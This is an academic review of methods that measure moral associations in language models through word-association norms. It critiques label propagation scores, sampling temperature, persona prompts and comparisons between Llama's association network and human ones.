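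Nobody has a correct list of reasons for moralizing cigarettes, so Ramezani and Xu compared their keywords with reasons that GPT-4 suggested. Only 15% of the keywords matched, compared with 4% of the nearest neighbours in a text embedding. The scores that Ramezani and Xu tested are plain proportions. Xiang and colleagues describe MAG as a method that spreads moral values through the local graph, but that step only produces the keywords.

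They ran three tests of the scores. The first used World Values Survey answers from the United States, the Netherlands, Argentina and Uruguay on issues such as abortion. They measured only how far the average answer was from neutral, ignoring whether people approved or disapproved. MAG predicted these distances better than GPT-3.5 and two kinds of text embedding, but worse than GPT-4. It did worst in Spanish, perhaps because the moral lexicon was machine-translated and did not account for the dialect of Argentina and Uruguay.

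For the second test, Ramezani and Xu used the average score of a text's words to predict whether annotators had labelled it as moral. On Reddit posts, MAG's predictions correlated with the labels at 0.48, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for the older embedding Word2Vec. MAG also beat GPT-4 on tweets and on a collection of short rules about behaviour. But averaging the scores of single words doesn't test whether a language model understands a sentence, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-4's grasp of morality, and weaker still about that of current models.

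As a control, Ramezani and Xu replaced the moral lexicon with a list of emotion words. The correlation fell to 0.26 on the Reddit posts, and from 0.24 to 0.07 on the rules about behaviour, so MAG seems to measure something more specific than emotional content. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the moral list is nearly three times as long as the emotion list and will match more responses for that reason alone.

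The third test, which Xiang and colleagues later adopted for their own method, used the eMFD as the answer key.

### Spreading scores through the whole network

MAG gives a cue a score of zero if none of its responses is on the list, even if those responses lead straight to moral words. Xiang and colleagues therefore joined all the cues into one network and let scores travel across several links. They used a rule that Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, proposed for labelling a large set of items when only a few have labels:

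*F*(*t*+1) = *αSF*(*t*) + (1 − *α*)*F*(0), with *S* = *D*^(−1/2) *W* *D*^(−1/2)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *F*(*t*) is a table of scores after *t* steps, with a row for every word and a column for each of the five foundations.
- *F*(0) is the starting table. The seed words have their MFD 2.0 values, and all other words have zeros.
- *W* is the table of link weights.
- *D* contains each word's total link weight, on the diagonal of an otherwise empty table.
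- *S* is *W* after rescaling. The weight of the link between two words is divided by the square root of the product of their totals, so a link to a word that people mention in response to almost everything counts for less.
- *α* is a number between 0 and 1. It sets how much of a word's new score comes from its neighbours, and the remaining 1 − *α* comes from its starting value.

Suppose a network contains only *betrayal*, *affair* and *hotel*, in a chain with equal links, and *betrayal* starts at −1 while the others start at 0. *Affair* has two links and the other words have one, so each link's rescaled weight is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With *α* = 0.75, the first step leaves *betrayal* with a quarter of its starting value, −0.25. *Affair* receives 0.75 × 0.71 × (−1) = −0.53, and *hotel* stays at 0. The second step passes some of *affair*'s score to both neighbours, giving −0.53 for *betrayal*,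 −0.13 for *affair* and −0.28 for *hotel*. The changes shrink with each step, and the scores settle at about −0.41, −0.30 and −0.16, respectively.

With *α* = 0.9, the scores settle at about −0.31 for *betrayal*, −0.33 for *affair* and −0.21 for *hotel*. The negative score has spread further, and *affair* is now more negative than the seed word, *betrayal*, because it has more links. As *α* approaches 1, the scores approach −0.25, −0.35 and −0.25. *Hotel* then has the same score as *betrayal*, because the scores reflect only how many links each word has.

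There is also a formula that gives the final scores directly:

*F*\* = (1 − *α*)(*I* − *αS*)^(−1) *F*(0)

*I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues leave out the factor (1 − *α*), which multiplies all the scores in a network by the same amount and does not affect their order. *Identifying noisy labels with a transductive semi-supervised leave-one-out filter* (2020) analyses the same rule and points out that the influence of a label shrinks as a power of *α* with each step. After four steps, 0.32 of the influence remains at *α* = 0.75, and 0.66 at *α* = 0.9. No two words in the human network are more than three links apart, so at *α* = 0.9 much of a word's score comes from walks long enough to have started at almost any other word.

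Xiang and colleagues tuned *α* separately for each network, and their main text gives 0.75 for the human network and 0.9 for Llama's. They explain that the human network has nearly twice as many links, so scores spread through it more easily and a lower *α* is enough. However, their appendix swaps the two values, which would undermine that explanation. The discrepancy probably makes little difference to the correlations, which hardly changed over a wide range of *α*. It may matter more for the lists of most negative words, since a higher *α* favours words with many links.

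The rule also treats all links alike. Xiang and colleagues observe that responses to virtue words are often synonyms or antonyms, but every link in the network has a positive weight, so a virtue passes part of its good score to its opposite. Other links have no moral content. One of the most common human responses to *prejudice* is *pride*, presumably because of Jane Austen's novel, and this link passes on moral scores just as the link to *racism* does. Links also have no direction, so if many people answer *affair* to *betrayal* and nobody answers *betrayal* to *affair*, scores still flow both ways. With hundreds of thousands of links, some of these errors will cancel out, but an individual word's score may come from a few odd links.

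Seed words would match the eMFD partly because they keep some of their starting score, so Xiang and colleagues subtracted the starting values before making the comparison. This doesn't remove the part of a seed's value that spreads to its neighbours and back. In the three-word chain at *α* = 0.75, *betrayal* starts at −1, and its final score is made up of −0.25 kept directly from that value and −0.16 that returns through the chain. The returning part must be much smaller in a network where each word has more than a hundred links. Leaving out one seed at a time and rerunning the method would remove it completely.

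### How well the scores match the eMFD

These are the correlations with the eMFD for Ramezani and Xu's three methods, all from their own paper, and for the two networks of Xiang and colleagues:

| Foundation | Word2Vec | GPT-3.5 | Local method (MAG) | Global method, human network | Global method, Llama's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
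| Loyalty | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Sanctity | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

On human data, the global method did better than the local one overall, and much better on care and sanctity. Xiang and colleagues report that it did worse on authority and loyalty, but they probably swapped two of the local method's scores by accident. Their table gives the local method 0.21 for authority and 0.30 for loyalty, while Ramezani and Xu's original table has these two reversed and otherwise matches. By the original figures, the global method did worse only on authority, though by a wide margin (0.19 against 0.30).

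Xiang and colleagues credit the improvement to the longer paths that scores can take. This may be right, but they tuned *α* on eMFD words, which favours their method because MAG's scores have no setting to tune. The two teams may also have used different parts of the eMFD. Ramezani and Xu compared MAG's unsigned scores with the eMFD's probabilities, while Xiang and colleagues, whose scores are signed, may have used its sentiment scores. If they did, the 0.20 measures how well associations predict which words belong to moral passages, and the 0.28 measures how well they predict the tone of the passages. The difference between the two numbers would then not be evidence about whether long paths help.

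All the correlations in the table are modest. They are statistically significant, but with more than 1,500 words for each foundation, almost any correlation would be. A correlation of 0.28 means that the network accounts for about 8% of the variation in the key's ranking of words. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, the human network and the eMFD would agree on which of two random words has the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They would agree about 66% of the time for care and about 56% for authority.

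This is enough to show that associations contain some moral information, and it may be enough to compare averages over large groups of words, but it is not enough to support conclusions about a single word. Words at the top of a ranking are especially risky to interpret, because a word can get there through a large error as well as through a strong moral association. *Betrayal* came out as the most negative word in Llama's network, which is a reason to examine its links before concluding anything about how the model represents betrayal.

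The networks may be better than the correlations suggest, because part of the fault lies with the eMFD, the key used to judge them. Its scores come from words in running text, while the networks' scores come from words on their own. Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021) foresaw this problem in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* and supplied a second version for experiments that show people single words. This version has only 689 entries and assigns each word to the foundation with the highest probability. It might have been a fairer key for an association test, which also presents single words, but it would not have been independent of text either, because it comes from the same annotated articles.

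### Why Llama's network does as well as the human one

The human and model networks could differ considerably and still match the key equally well. Two sets of scores that correlate with a third at 0.28 and 0.29 can have any correlation with each other from −0.84 to 1. When Zhang and Ma compared association networks from several models with human ones, Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest links in common with people. Its correlation of 0.29 must therefore come partly from different links.

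The eMFD's bias toward text would provide such a route. Zhang and Ma's study helps to test this explanation because its key consisted of people's ratings of single words for valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness (how directly people can experience a thing through the senses). Associations from both people and models predicted the ratings to some extent, but human associations gave the highest correlations for all four. The tie between people and Llama on the eMFD therefore does not hold when the key consists of ratings.

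This favours the text explanation but doesn't settle it. Pleasantness, excitement and concreteness are not moral properties, and models might be worse than people at representing feelings but just as good at representing morals. Zhang and Ma also predicted ratings from similarities between words rather than by spreading scores from seed words. Still, human associations better predicted the properties that people rated directly, so an auditor should not treat the two networks as equally accurate.

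### Moral change over time

Associations can also show how moral views change, if they were collected at the right times. Ramezani and Xu used associations from the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay, collected before the COVID-19 pandemic and from December 2020 onward. They found new moral associations for 43 of 107 pandemic-related words (40%), such as *protocol*, and for 64 of 150 control words (43%), such as *rain*. The proportions were almost the same, but the increases were larger for the pandemic words, a difference that was only just significant (*p* = 0.04).

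No comparable norms exist for earlier periods. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (2026), Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues tried to reconstruct the missing scores from old texts. Their system, HistMoral, covers more than 20,000 concepts in American writing from the 1850s to the 2000s, and in *The New York Times* from 1987 to 2007.

The first two scores are based on present-day associations. If *M* of a word's *T* responses are moral words, its moral relevance is *M*/*T*, the same proportion as in MAG. If *P* of those moral responses are positive and *N* are negative, its moral polarity is (*P* − *N*)/(2*T*) + 1/2, which equals 0.5 when there are as many positive as negative moral responses. A word with 100 responses, 3 morally positive and 17 morally negative, therefore has a relevance of 0.20 and a polarity of 0.43.

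The team also corrected the lexicon. MFD 2.0 lists *war* as a virtue word for loyalty, so they used people's pleasantness ratings to move unpleasant virtue words to the negative side and pleasant vice words to the positive side. They also removed *mother*, *father*, *order*, *clean* and several other words that often have no moral sense. These corrections are sensible and audits could adopt them, but one drawback is that a word's moral sign now depends partly on how pleasant people find it.

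HistMoral then learns to predict the scores from text. For each word, its input is a list of the word's most frequent neighbors and an average of the activations that BERT, an older language model, computes for the word. The team trained the system on the most recent texts, where they could compare its predictions with scores from real associations, and then applied it to earlier decades. On present-day words held back from training, its predictions correlated at about 0.67 with the real scores for both relevance and polarity.

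Averaged over 117 categories of concepts, HistMoral's relevance scores had a correlation of 0.74 with those from human associations, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o's estimates. HistMoral had an advantage because it had learned from scores based on the same associations, including those for many of the words in the categories.

No one can check the historical scores directly, so Ramezani and colleagues looked for changes that historians would expect. The moral relevance of *Axis* rises sharply in the 1940s and again in the 2000s, when George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". Countries and peoples have slightly higher relevance and slightly lower polarity when they are at war than in peacetime. Names of diseases such as cholera score far above random words, and the gap remains when the comparison words are equally unpleasant.

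The result for diseases is less impressive than it looks, because the lexicon counts words like *death* and *unhealthy* as moral. A disease will bring these words to mind even for people who think nobody is to blame for it. Choosing equally unpleasant comparison words doesn't solve this, since an unpleasant word such as *traffic* has no particular connection with illness. The same problem affects *cigarette* in MAG, where a smoker who only worries about lung cancer can raise the word's moral score.

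In the *New York Times* data, products whose polarity fell tended to become more expensive, although earlier research had found that people are willing to pay less for products they consider immoral. Ramezani and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including taxes on unhealthy goods and public anger about the price rises themselves. If anger is the reason, the score reflects what newspapers were complaining about that year rather than a lasting moral view of petrol or beef.

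HistMoral, which sees only text, can learn to predict scores derived from human associations with a correlation of 0.67, far above the correlation of 0.28 between the human network's scores and the eMFD. Text evidently contains much of the moral information in people's associations, so a language model such as Llama could pick up much of it without any experience of the world. But a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and HistMoral was trained on thousands of human scores. A language model taking an association test doesn't have such scores to learn from, and its answers also depend on the prompt and on how researchers sample them.

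## Collecting word associations from a language model

A model's association norms are a random sample of its output, drawn under settings that researchers choose. The second premise of the audit argument requires the norms to stay similar when researchers sample again or make reasonable changes to the settings.

### The standard procedure

In most studies, researchers imitate the Small World of Words, the large collection of human word associations. They give the model one cue, ask for three words, and repeat the request 100 times to stand in for 100 participants. Xiang and colleagues also reused the instructions given to human participants. They told the model that an adult knows about 40,000 words, invited it to help scientists by playing "the game of word associations", and asked for the first three words that came to mind. They added only the requirement that the model answer with three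 words separated by commas and no explanation.

The 100 runs estimate the model's probabilities. If a word has a 20% chance of coming first, it will usually come first in 12 to 28 of them. If its chance is 1%, there is a 37% probability that it never comes first. A hundred runs therefore measure the common responses fairly well, but which rare ones enter the network depends on chance. Reading the probabilities directly would avoid this problem, but Xiao, Duan and colleagues found in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon* (2025) that many of the most likely tokens are only fragments of words, such as "un".

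### The LLM World of Words

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) published a ready-made set of model associations, LWOW, in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*. They gave the 12,282 cues from the human collection to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and obtained more than 3 million responses from each. Their prompt, which is similar but not identical to the human instructions, asks for answers that are as short as possible and includes an example, *sea*, with the responses *water*, *beach* and *sun*.

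The researchers cleaned the human and model responses in the same way. They lowercased the text, removed articles from the start of responses, restored missing spaces (*throwout* became *throw out*), corrected spelling, and made plural nouns singular. Some cues became identical after cleaning, which gave them more than 100 runs, so the researchers kept a random 100 for each. Where a model had produced too few, they filled the gaps with blanks. They also deleted responses that repeated the cue or another response from the same run. This left 11,545 cues.

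They did not try to remove nonsense from the published data, because no simple rule identifies it. Mistral often responded with *input* or *output*, words from the prompt, which make sense for *feedback* but not for *monkey*. (The human data have their own oddities, including "accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations".)

People gave 116,640 different responses, Llama 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275. To build networks, Abramski and colleagues dropped words that are not in WordNet and links that occurred only once. This removed 73% of the human links but only 29% of Llama's, presumably because many human responses come from a single person while Llama repeats even its unusual ones. After filtering, Llama's network had 546,866 links and the human network had 317,344. In Xiang and colleagues' networks, the human network had more links than Llama's, so their explanation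 of why moral scores spread more easily through the human network depends on how one builds the networks.

The links between words also differ. Among the words that a model's network shared with the human one, 81% of Llama's links were missing from the human network, compared with 51% of Mistral's and 24% of Haiku's. Haiku mostly gave responses that people also give, but its network lacked 84% of the human links.

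Abramski and colleagues checked their data with semantic priming, the effect that makes people recognise *nurse* as a word faster after *doctor* than after *doctrine*. For 50 target words, they simulated activation spreading from the preceding word and measured how much reached the target. In all four networks, more activation reached the target from a related word than from an unrelated one. The amount correlated with people's reaction times at −0.63 in the human network and at −0.61 to −0.66 in the models' networks. The models' responses therefore contain ordinary word knowledge. But the test is too easy to separate good networks from poor ones, since Haiku's network did best even though its responses had about an eighth of the variety of the human ones.

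Temperature has a large effect on the result, but Abramski and colleagues did not report the temperature they used. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (*Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, 2026) asked them for it without success, and suspect from their own trials that it was not the usual default of 1.

### What temperature changes

Xiang and colleagues chose Llama's temperature by testing several values on 400 random cues. They wanted the responses to match people's in variety, measured by the number of distinct words, and in split-half reliability, which they calculated by randomly splitting the model's runs instead of the participants. As the temperature rose, variety increased and reliability fell until both came close to the human values, and the team settled on 2.1.

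A temperature of 2.1 is unusually high. Xiao and colleagues ran a larger version of Llama 3.1 at its default of 0.6. If one word scores two points above another, it is 28 times as likely at 0.6 but only 2.6 times as likely at 2.1. Raising the temperature doesn't change the ranking of single-token words, so the model's most common responses should change little. Rarer responses, which supply many of a network's links, become much more frequent. The network at 2.1 therefore describes output that ordinary users of Llama would seldom see.

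Rodriguez and colleagues measured what the extra variety costs. They ran LWOW's prompt on 490 cues at four temperatures, using Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, and analysed only the first response in each run. For variety, they counted the distinct first responses to each cue. For typicality, they compared each response's strength among people with that of the other human responses to the same cue:

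typicality of a response = (its human strength − average human strength) / standard deviation

A response that no person gave has a strength of zero. Averaging strength over all the runs shows how closely a model's responses match common human ones. At temperature 1, for example, *sand* was the response to *beach* in 49% of Mistral's runs, 31% of Llama's and 100% of Qwen's. Among people, the figure was 47%. The table gives the average number of distinct responses per cue, with typicality in brackets. The human average was 38.4 (1.67).

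| Temperature | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 (1.62) | 1.5 (2.07) | 1.1 (2.60) |
| 1 | 14.5 (1.50) | 6.8 (1.81) | 1.4 (2.56) |
| 1.5 | 24.6 (0.97) | 16.5 (1.41) | 1.8 (2.52) |
| 2 | 33.8 (0.63) | 27.5 (1.00) | 2.6 (2.47) |

No setting matched people on both the number of distinct responses and their typicality. At temperature 2, close to Xiang and colleagues' choice, Llama gave 27.5 distinct responses per cue, but its typicality was far below the human figure, so many of the added words must have been ones that few or no people would give. These numbers don't apply exactly to Xiang and colleagues' network, because they used different prompts and included all three responses. Even so, a good part of the human-looking variety in their Llama network probably consists of links that people don't share.

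Qwen scored above people on typicality because it gave the most common answer nearly every time, which most people do not. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single "prototypical" participant. Changing the temperature hardly affected its answers, probably because its preferred word was much more likely than any other. If a word's logit is ten points above the next word's, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 1 and still 148 to 1 at temperature 2. Rodriguez and colleagues think Qwen answers this way because of its size, but this is a guess, since it was the only large model tested and came from a different developer than the smaller ones.

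Temperature had almost no effect on how common or concrete the responses were relative to their cues. If an audit finds that a model's responses are more abstract than people's, temperature is therefore unlikely to be the reason. The 490 cues were sampled from general vocabulary, though, so this may not hold for moral words.

### Overlap with human responses

Xiang and colleagues compared the finished Llama data with the human data on 279 cues from the MFD 2.0, with equal numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives. They ranked Llama's responses by frequency and calculated what share of the top *k* also occurred among the human responses to the same cue. For the top response the agreement was almost perfect, and for the top ten it was just under 80%. It continued to fall further down the list. The nearest neighbours in a Word2Vec embedding did noticeably worse, especially near the top. (*Which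 Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better*, which compares embeddings with prompted models on five association tasks, found that neither approach was human-like on all five.)

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a hundred people produce a long list of responses and a match anywhere on it counts. A match doesn't mean that people and Llama have the same most frequent response. For *church*, people's was *steeple* and Llama's was *altar*. Xiang and colleagues also correlated the association strengths, but only for responses that both people and Llama gave, which leaves out the clearest disagreements.

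Two groups of people wouldn't give exactly the same associations, so a model shouldn't be expected to match human responses completely. Vintar and Javoršek (2025) discuss this ceiling in *The truth is no diaper*, a study of Slovene. They took 20 very positive and 20 very negative cues, including the verb *betray*, from norms collected from 1,396 people, and asked three models for three words that each cue reminded them of. The overlap with human responses was 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 14% for GaMS-9B, a smaller model with extra training in Slovene. That is 28, 22 and 17 words out of 120, so the ranking of the models depends on differences of five or six words.

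Vintar and Javoršek add that the overlap between people typically does not exceed 40%. If so, Claude reached more than half of the attainable overlap. But they cite no data for the figure, and the ceiling must depend on the comparison, since two individuals who give three words each will share far less than two groups of a hundred. Auditors can calculate their own ceiling by splitting the human participants into two groups and scoring one against the other exactly as they score the model. Some responses would be too unusual for any model or second group to match, such as "rainy meadow", which one Slovene participant gave for *death*.

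### A hundred runs and a hundred people

When human norms have a reliability of 0.75, another hundred people from the same population would probably produce similar norms. When a model's norms have a reliability of 0.75, another hundred runs would. An auditor can raise the model's figure at will by leaving the program running. The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula is

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

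where *n* is how many times larger the full sample is than the one that gave the correlation *r*. If sets of 50 runs correlate at 0.6, then 1,000 runs (*n* = 20) have a reliability of 0.97. The estimate of the model's probabilities has become more precise, but nobody new has answered.

Suppose that 60% of the responses to *abortion* are *choice* and 40% are *death* (invented figures). If the responses came from people, some might always think of *choice* and others always of *death*, or everyone might have both words in mind and happen to give one of them. Responses to a single cue can't distinguish these cases, because each person sees it once. But the participants in the Small World of Words each answered 14 to 18 cues and gave their age, gender and education, so researchers can look for groups whose responses differ. They can't do this with a model's runs, because its fortieth run on *abortion*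 has no connection with its fortieth run on *baby*. High reliability in a model shows that its output distribution is stable, but doesn't measure agreement within a population.

On the second premise, an auditor needs a stable distribution because the object of study is one model. Comparing the variety of its answers with that of a group of people is harder. If one person could answer the same cue a hundred times with no memory of the earlier answers, he would presumably also give fewer different words than a hundred people do. A model's low variety therefore doesn't prove that its concept is impoverished. Raising the temperature until the model gives as many different words as the group makes one distribution imitate the differences between many people, and Rodriguez and colleagues' typicality scores suggest that the imitation is poor.

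### Persona prompts

Another way to get varied responses is to give the model a different identity in each run. Xiao and colleagues did this when they matched 1,061,729 trials by native English speakers with the same number from GPT-4o and from Llama-3.1-70B. The prompt for each model trial described the original participant, for instance as a 33-year-old woman who grew up in Australia.

The responses remained much less varied than people's. Xiao and colleagues measured variety by entropy, where one bit less corresponds to half as many equally likely responses. GPT-4o's responses had 2.86 bits less entropy than people's and Llama's had 2.91 bits less, which corresponds to about a seventh as many equally likely responses. The personas also did not reproduce differences between education levels well. Responses from people with a bachelor's degree had 0.31 bits more entropy than those from people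 who had finished only high school. The difference was 0.05 bits for GPT-4o and not significant for Llama. The models came closer to the human pattern for gender.

Xiao and colleagues ran no matching trials without personas, so their data can't show whether the personas increased variety. They also suggest that fuller persona descriptions might work better than a few demographic facts. For now, there is little reason to treat persona runs as a sample of a population. A commentary from the National University of Singapore, *What is the Value of Human Word Associations* (2025), warns that model responses miss part of the range of human ones, although using models saves time and money.

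### Refusals, instruction tuning and leaked norms

Models may decline to answer some cues or avoid some responses. Xiao and colleagues found that *sex* was more prominent among people's responses and *computer* among the models'. They suspect that developers' controls on vulgar content play a part, though probably a small one, and they report no count of refusals. In LWOW, missing responses make up 1.7% to 5.6% of the models' data and 9.1% of people's, so refusals can't be common overall. They could still be common for the sensitive cues that matter most to a moral audit. With 11,545 cues in total, refusing every request about 50 of them would raise a model's rate of missing responses by only 0.4 percentage points. Auditors should therefore report missing responses for each cue, although this would not show when a model replaces an offensive word with a milder one.

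Instruction tuning could produce that kind of substitution and could also explain part of the low variety, since it rewards a model for giving a good answer rather than a range of them. To find out, researchers would have to run the same test on a model before and after tuning. Xiang, Rodriguez, Xiao and their colleagues all used only tuned models, so their results can't distinguish between what a model learned from text and what its developers added later.

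Xiang and colleagues don't test whether the human norms were in Llama's training data. Their prompt might make any leakage worse, because it repeats the Small World of Words instructions. Wholesale memorization is unlikely, since LWOW's Llama network lacks 70% of the human links between shared words. Partial memorization could still raise the agreement on the most common responses, where the overlap is highest. Researchers could test for this by collecting human responses to cues that appear in no published norms. If the overlap were clearly lower for those cues than for similar published ones, leakage would be the likely reason.

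### Other wordings and newer models

The effect of the instructions' wording remains largely untested. One study gave Llama-3.1-8B the human instructions and two others gave it LWOW's prompt, but the temperature differed or went unreported, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording. The example responses in LWOW's prompt, *water*, *beach* and *sun*, could make a model more likely to produce concrete nouns. In Xiang and colleagues' ranking, *betrayal* came first with a normalised score of −43, followed by *prejudice* at −38, while the tenth word scored −28. With that margin, *betrayal* would probably stay in the top ten if responses were sampled again at the same settings. Whether it would stay there at temperature 1 or with another prompt is unknown, but a few more rounds of sampling would be enough to find out.

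Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) collected the most recent large dataset for *From Associations to Activations*. They asked eight open models for five associations to each of 5,000 common nouns, with 126 runs per noun. On average, the roughly 623 usable responses to a noun contained only 22 different words, from 14 for Gemma 2 9B to 32 for Rnj-1. In Rodriguez and colleagues' human data, a hundred first responses contained 38 different words, though the cues were a broader mix.

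All eight models are instruction-tuned and date from 2023 to 2025. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, a study from November 2026, still uses LWOW's three models. None of these datasets includes a model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether today's strongest models respond more like Llama or like Qwen. If they resemble Qwen, their norms will be very stable but will contain few links, which will limit methods that spread moral scores through a network.

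## How models' associations with moral words differ from people's

Xiang and colleagues still provide the most detailed comparison between a model's moral vocabulary and people's. They spread moral scores through the human network and Llama's, added up each word's scores on the five foundations, and ranked the roughly 12,000 cues by the total. They then scaled the totals by the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half of a network's words lie. On this scale, a score of 1 or −1 is unremarkable.

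### The best and worst words

These are the ten words at each end of the two rankings:

| | Human network | Llama's network |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive | church (62), religion (53), God (48), priest (37), holy (35), religious (34), catholic (33), kind (30), caring (26), worship (26) | church (52), kindness (41), religion (40), priest (36), prayer (34), bible (34), faith (34), family (33), compassion (32), holy (30) |
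| Most negative | disgusting (−28), traitor (−27), vomit (−27), hurt (−26), dirty (−26), pain (−25), bad (−25), thief (−24), gross (−24), sick (−24) | betrayal (−43), prejudice (−38), cheating (−37), disgusting (−36), discrimination (−33), dishonest (−32), deception (−31), dishonesty (−30), racism (−30), infidelity (−28) |

The positive lists share four words and some near matches, such as *kind* and *kindness*, but the negative lists share only *disgusting*. In the human network, six of the ten worst words scored most strongly on sanctity, and most of those six relate to dirt or disgust. *Hurt* and *pain*, also on the human list, refer to bodily harm. In Llama's network, nine of the ten worst words scored most strongly on fairness, and nearly all of those nine name social wrongs such as deceit and prejudice.

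Xiang and colleagues attribute the agreement on virtues to a shared Western culture in which religion has long been viewed positively. A simpler explanation is the choice of seed words. MFD 2.0 lists many religious words as virtue words for sanctity, so these words start with a positive score in both networks, and their scores then spread to one another.

People's and Llama's responses agree less well than the scores calculated from them. Only people gave *war* and *fear* as responses to *religion*, and *pedophile* as a response to *priest*. Llama's distinctive responses to the same cues included *rituals*, *scripture* and *chapel*. People evidently associate religious words with serious wrongs that Llama left out, yet these words score as highly virtuous in both networks. An auditor who looked only at the scores would miss this difference, which may be the most interesting moral difference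 in the data.

The networks' vice words also overlap more than the two lists suggest. For a later analysis, the team took the 50 most negative words for each foundation from each network and merged the two sets. Each merged set contained 60 to 70 words, so the networks shared 30 to 40 of their 50. Some of this overlap comes from using identical seeds. Still, the worst words within a foundation are mostly the same in both networks. The main difference is which foundation's vices rank highest when the scores are added up.

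Llama's fairness scores also seem to have spread too far. In Llama's network, *disgusting* scored most strongly on fairness, which makes little sense as a moral classification. The likely cause is a tightly linked group of fairness words whose scores spread to other negative words nearby.

### Responses to *prejudice* and *vomit*

The four most common responses to three of the cues show how the networks came to differ:

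| Cue | People | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| prejudice | pride, racism, black, race | bias, racism, discrimination, bigotry |
| racism | black, white, bad, prejudice | prejudice, discrimination, bigotry, inequality |
| vomit | puke, sick, gross, barf | nausea, sickness, stomach, stomachache |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that people draw on physical and emotional experience, while Llama relies on the statistics of text, including public discussion of discrimination. The responses are weak evidence for this because the team interprets similar ones differently. It takes people's synonyms for *vomit* as a sign of direct experience, but Llama's near-synonyms for *prejudice* as a sign of learning from text. People's most common response to *prejudice* also seems to come from text, in this case the title of a novel.

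Both lists of vices could simply reflect how scores spread through a network, because a bad word keeps more of its negative score if its neighbours are also bad words. Suppose *α*, the share of a score that comes from neighbours, is 0.75, and *prejudice* and *discrimination* both start at −1. If they are linked only to each other, both stay at −1. If *prejudice* is instead linked only to *pride*, which starts at 0, *prejudice* ends at −0.57 and *pride* at −0.43. *Prejudice* then loses almost half of its negative score without anyone judging it less wrong.

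In both networks, the worst words tend to be those that prompt other bad words as responses, and the table shows this pattern. People often respond to *racism* with the groups involved, such as *black* and *white*, which are not vice words, while Llama's responses are the names of other wrongs. People respond to *vomit* with *gross* and *sick*, which are among the ten worst words in their network, while Llama's responses are medical terms.

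Xiang and colleagues found further signs of this in Llama's network, where words such as *prejudice* and *discrimination* were often among the top responses to each other, and fairness words were more densely connected than in people's. The links of Llama's loyalty and authority words were about twice as strong in total as people's, while the totals for care and sanctity were similar.

Larger models also tend to answer with related words of the same kind. Vintar and Javoršek found that models' responses in Slovene usually kept the cue's part of speech and stayed close to its meaning. For *dangerous*, the models gave words such as *risky*, *hazardous* and *danger*, while people gave *man*, *dog* and *human*. These responses show that models and people associate different words with a cue, but not that a model represents prejudice as worse, or vomit as less bad, than people do.

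The choice between *barf* and *nausea* may also reflect register, since instruction tuning can lead a model to replace crude words with milder ones regardless of what it has learned about disgust.

### Words with opposite signs

Some words had a positive score in one network and a negative score in the other. Xiang and colleagues list twelve examples, including these:

| Word | Human network | Llama's network |
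|---|---|---|
| abortion | −0.45 | 1.5 |
| immigrant | −0.62 | 1.1 |
| homosexual | −0.55 | 1.03 |
| politician | −6.6 | 6.5 |
| jail | 0.06 | −3.15 |
| Soviet | 2.27 | −0.44 |
| bees | 0.23 | −0.82 |
| snob | 1.15 | −0.32 |

The results for *abortion*, *immigrant* and *homosexual* would be the study's most newsworthy if they held up, but the human scores for all three words are closer to the middle of the scale than those of most words. The scale runs from −43 to 62. The human network scores *snob* at 1.15 and *Soviet* at 2.27, though few English speakers would call either word morally positive. If the method can be off by one or two points for these words, it can be off by as much for *abortion*.

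Many of the 12,000 words have scores near zero, so a good number will also differ in sign by chance. Xiang and colleagues picked their examples from the words that differed, and they don't report how often the sign would change between two groups of people.

Another problem with *abortion* is that the norms pool the answers of people who regard it as a right and people who regard it as killing, and these can cancel out. A score near zero may therefore mean that people feel strongly in opposite directions, not that they see no moral issue. Llama's score of 1.5 can't be compared with a single human view of abortion, because the people in the sample disagree.

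*Politician* is the exception, with a gap of 13 points. Xiang and colleagues don't list the responses to it, but people may well have answered with complaints and Llama with the names of offices. This would be easy to check, and *politician* is a better word to start with than *abortion*.

### Emotion and concreteness

Xiang and colleagues also compared how emotional and how concrete the responses to negative words were. They did this for the merged sets of worst words for each foundation and for a much larger group of 6,941 negative words, more than half of all the cues. The figures are percentages of responses, with people's first and Llama's second:

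| Words | Emotional responses | Concrete responses |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 72, 61 | 35, 24 |
| Fairness | 67, 54 | 24, 12 |
| Loyalty | 69, 54 | 24, 12 |
| Authority | 67, 59 | 29, 16 |
| Sanctity | 69, 58 | 40, 33 |
| All 6,941 negative words | 66, 55 | 42, 36 |

All the differences are statistically significant, and the team describes Llama's associations as more "sterile" than people's. That may be right about concreteness, but the measure of emotion is badly flawed. A response counted as emotional if it appeared in a list of 13,915 English words that people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance. The list covers general vocabulary, so a word could count as emotional even if people had given it the lowest arousal ratings, meaning that it made them feel relaxed, bored or sleepy.

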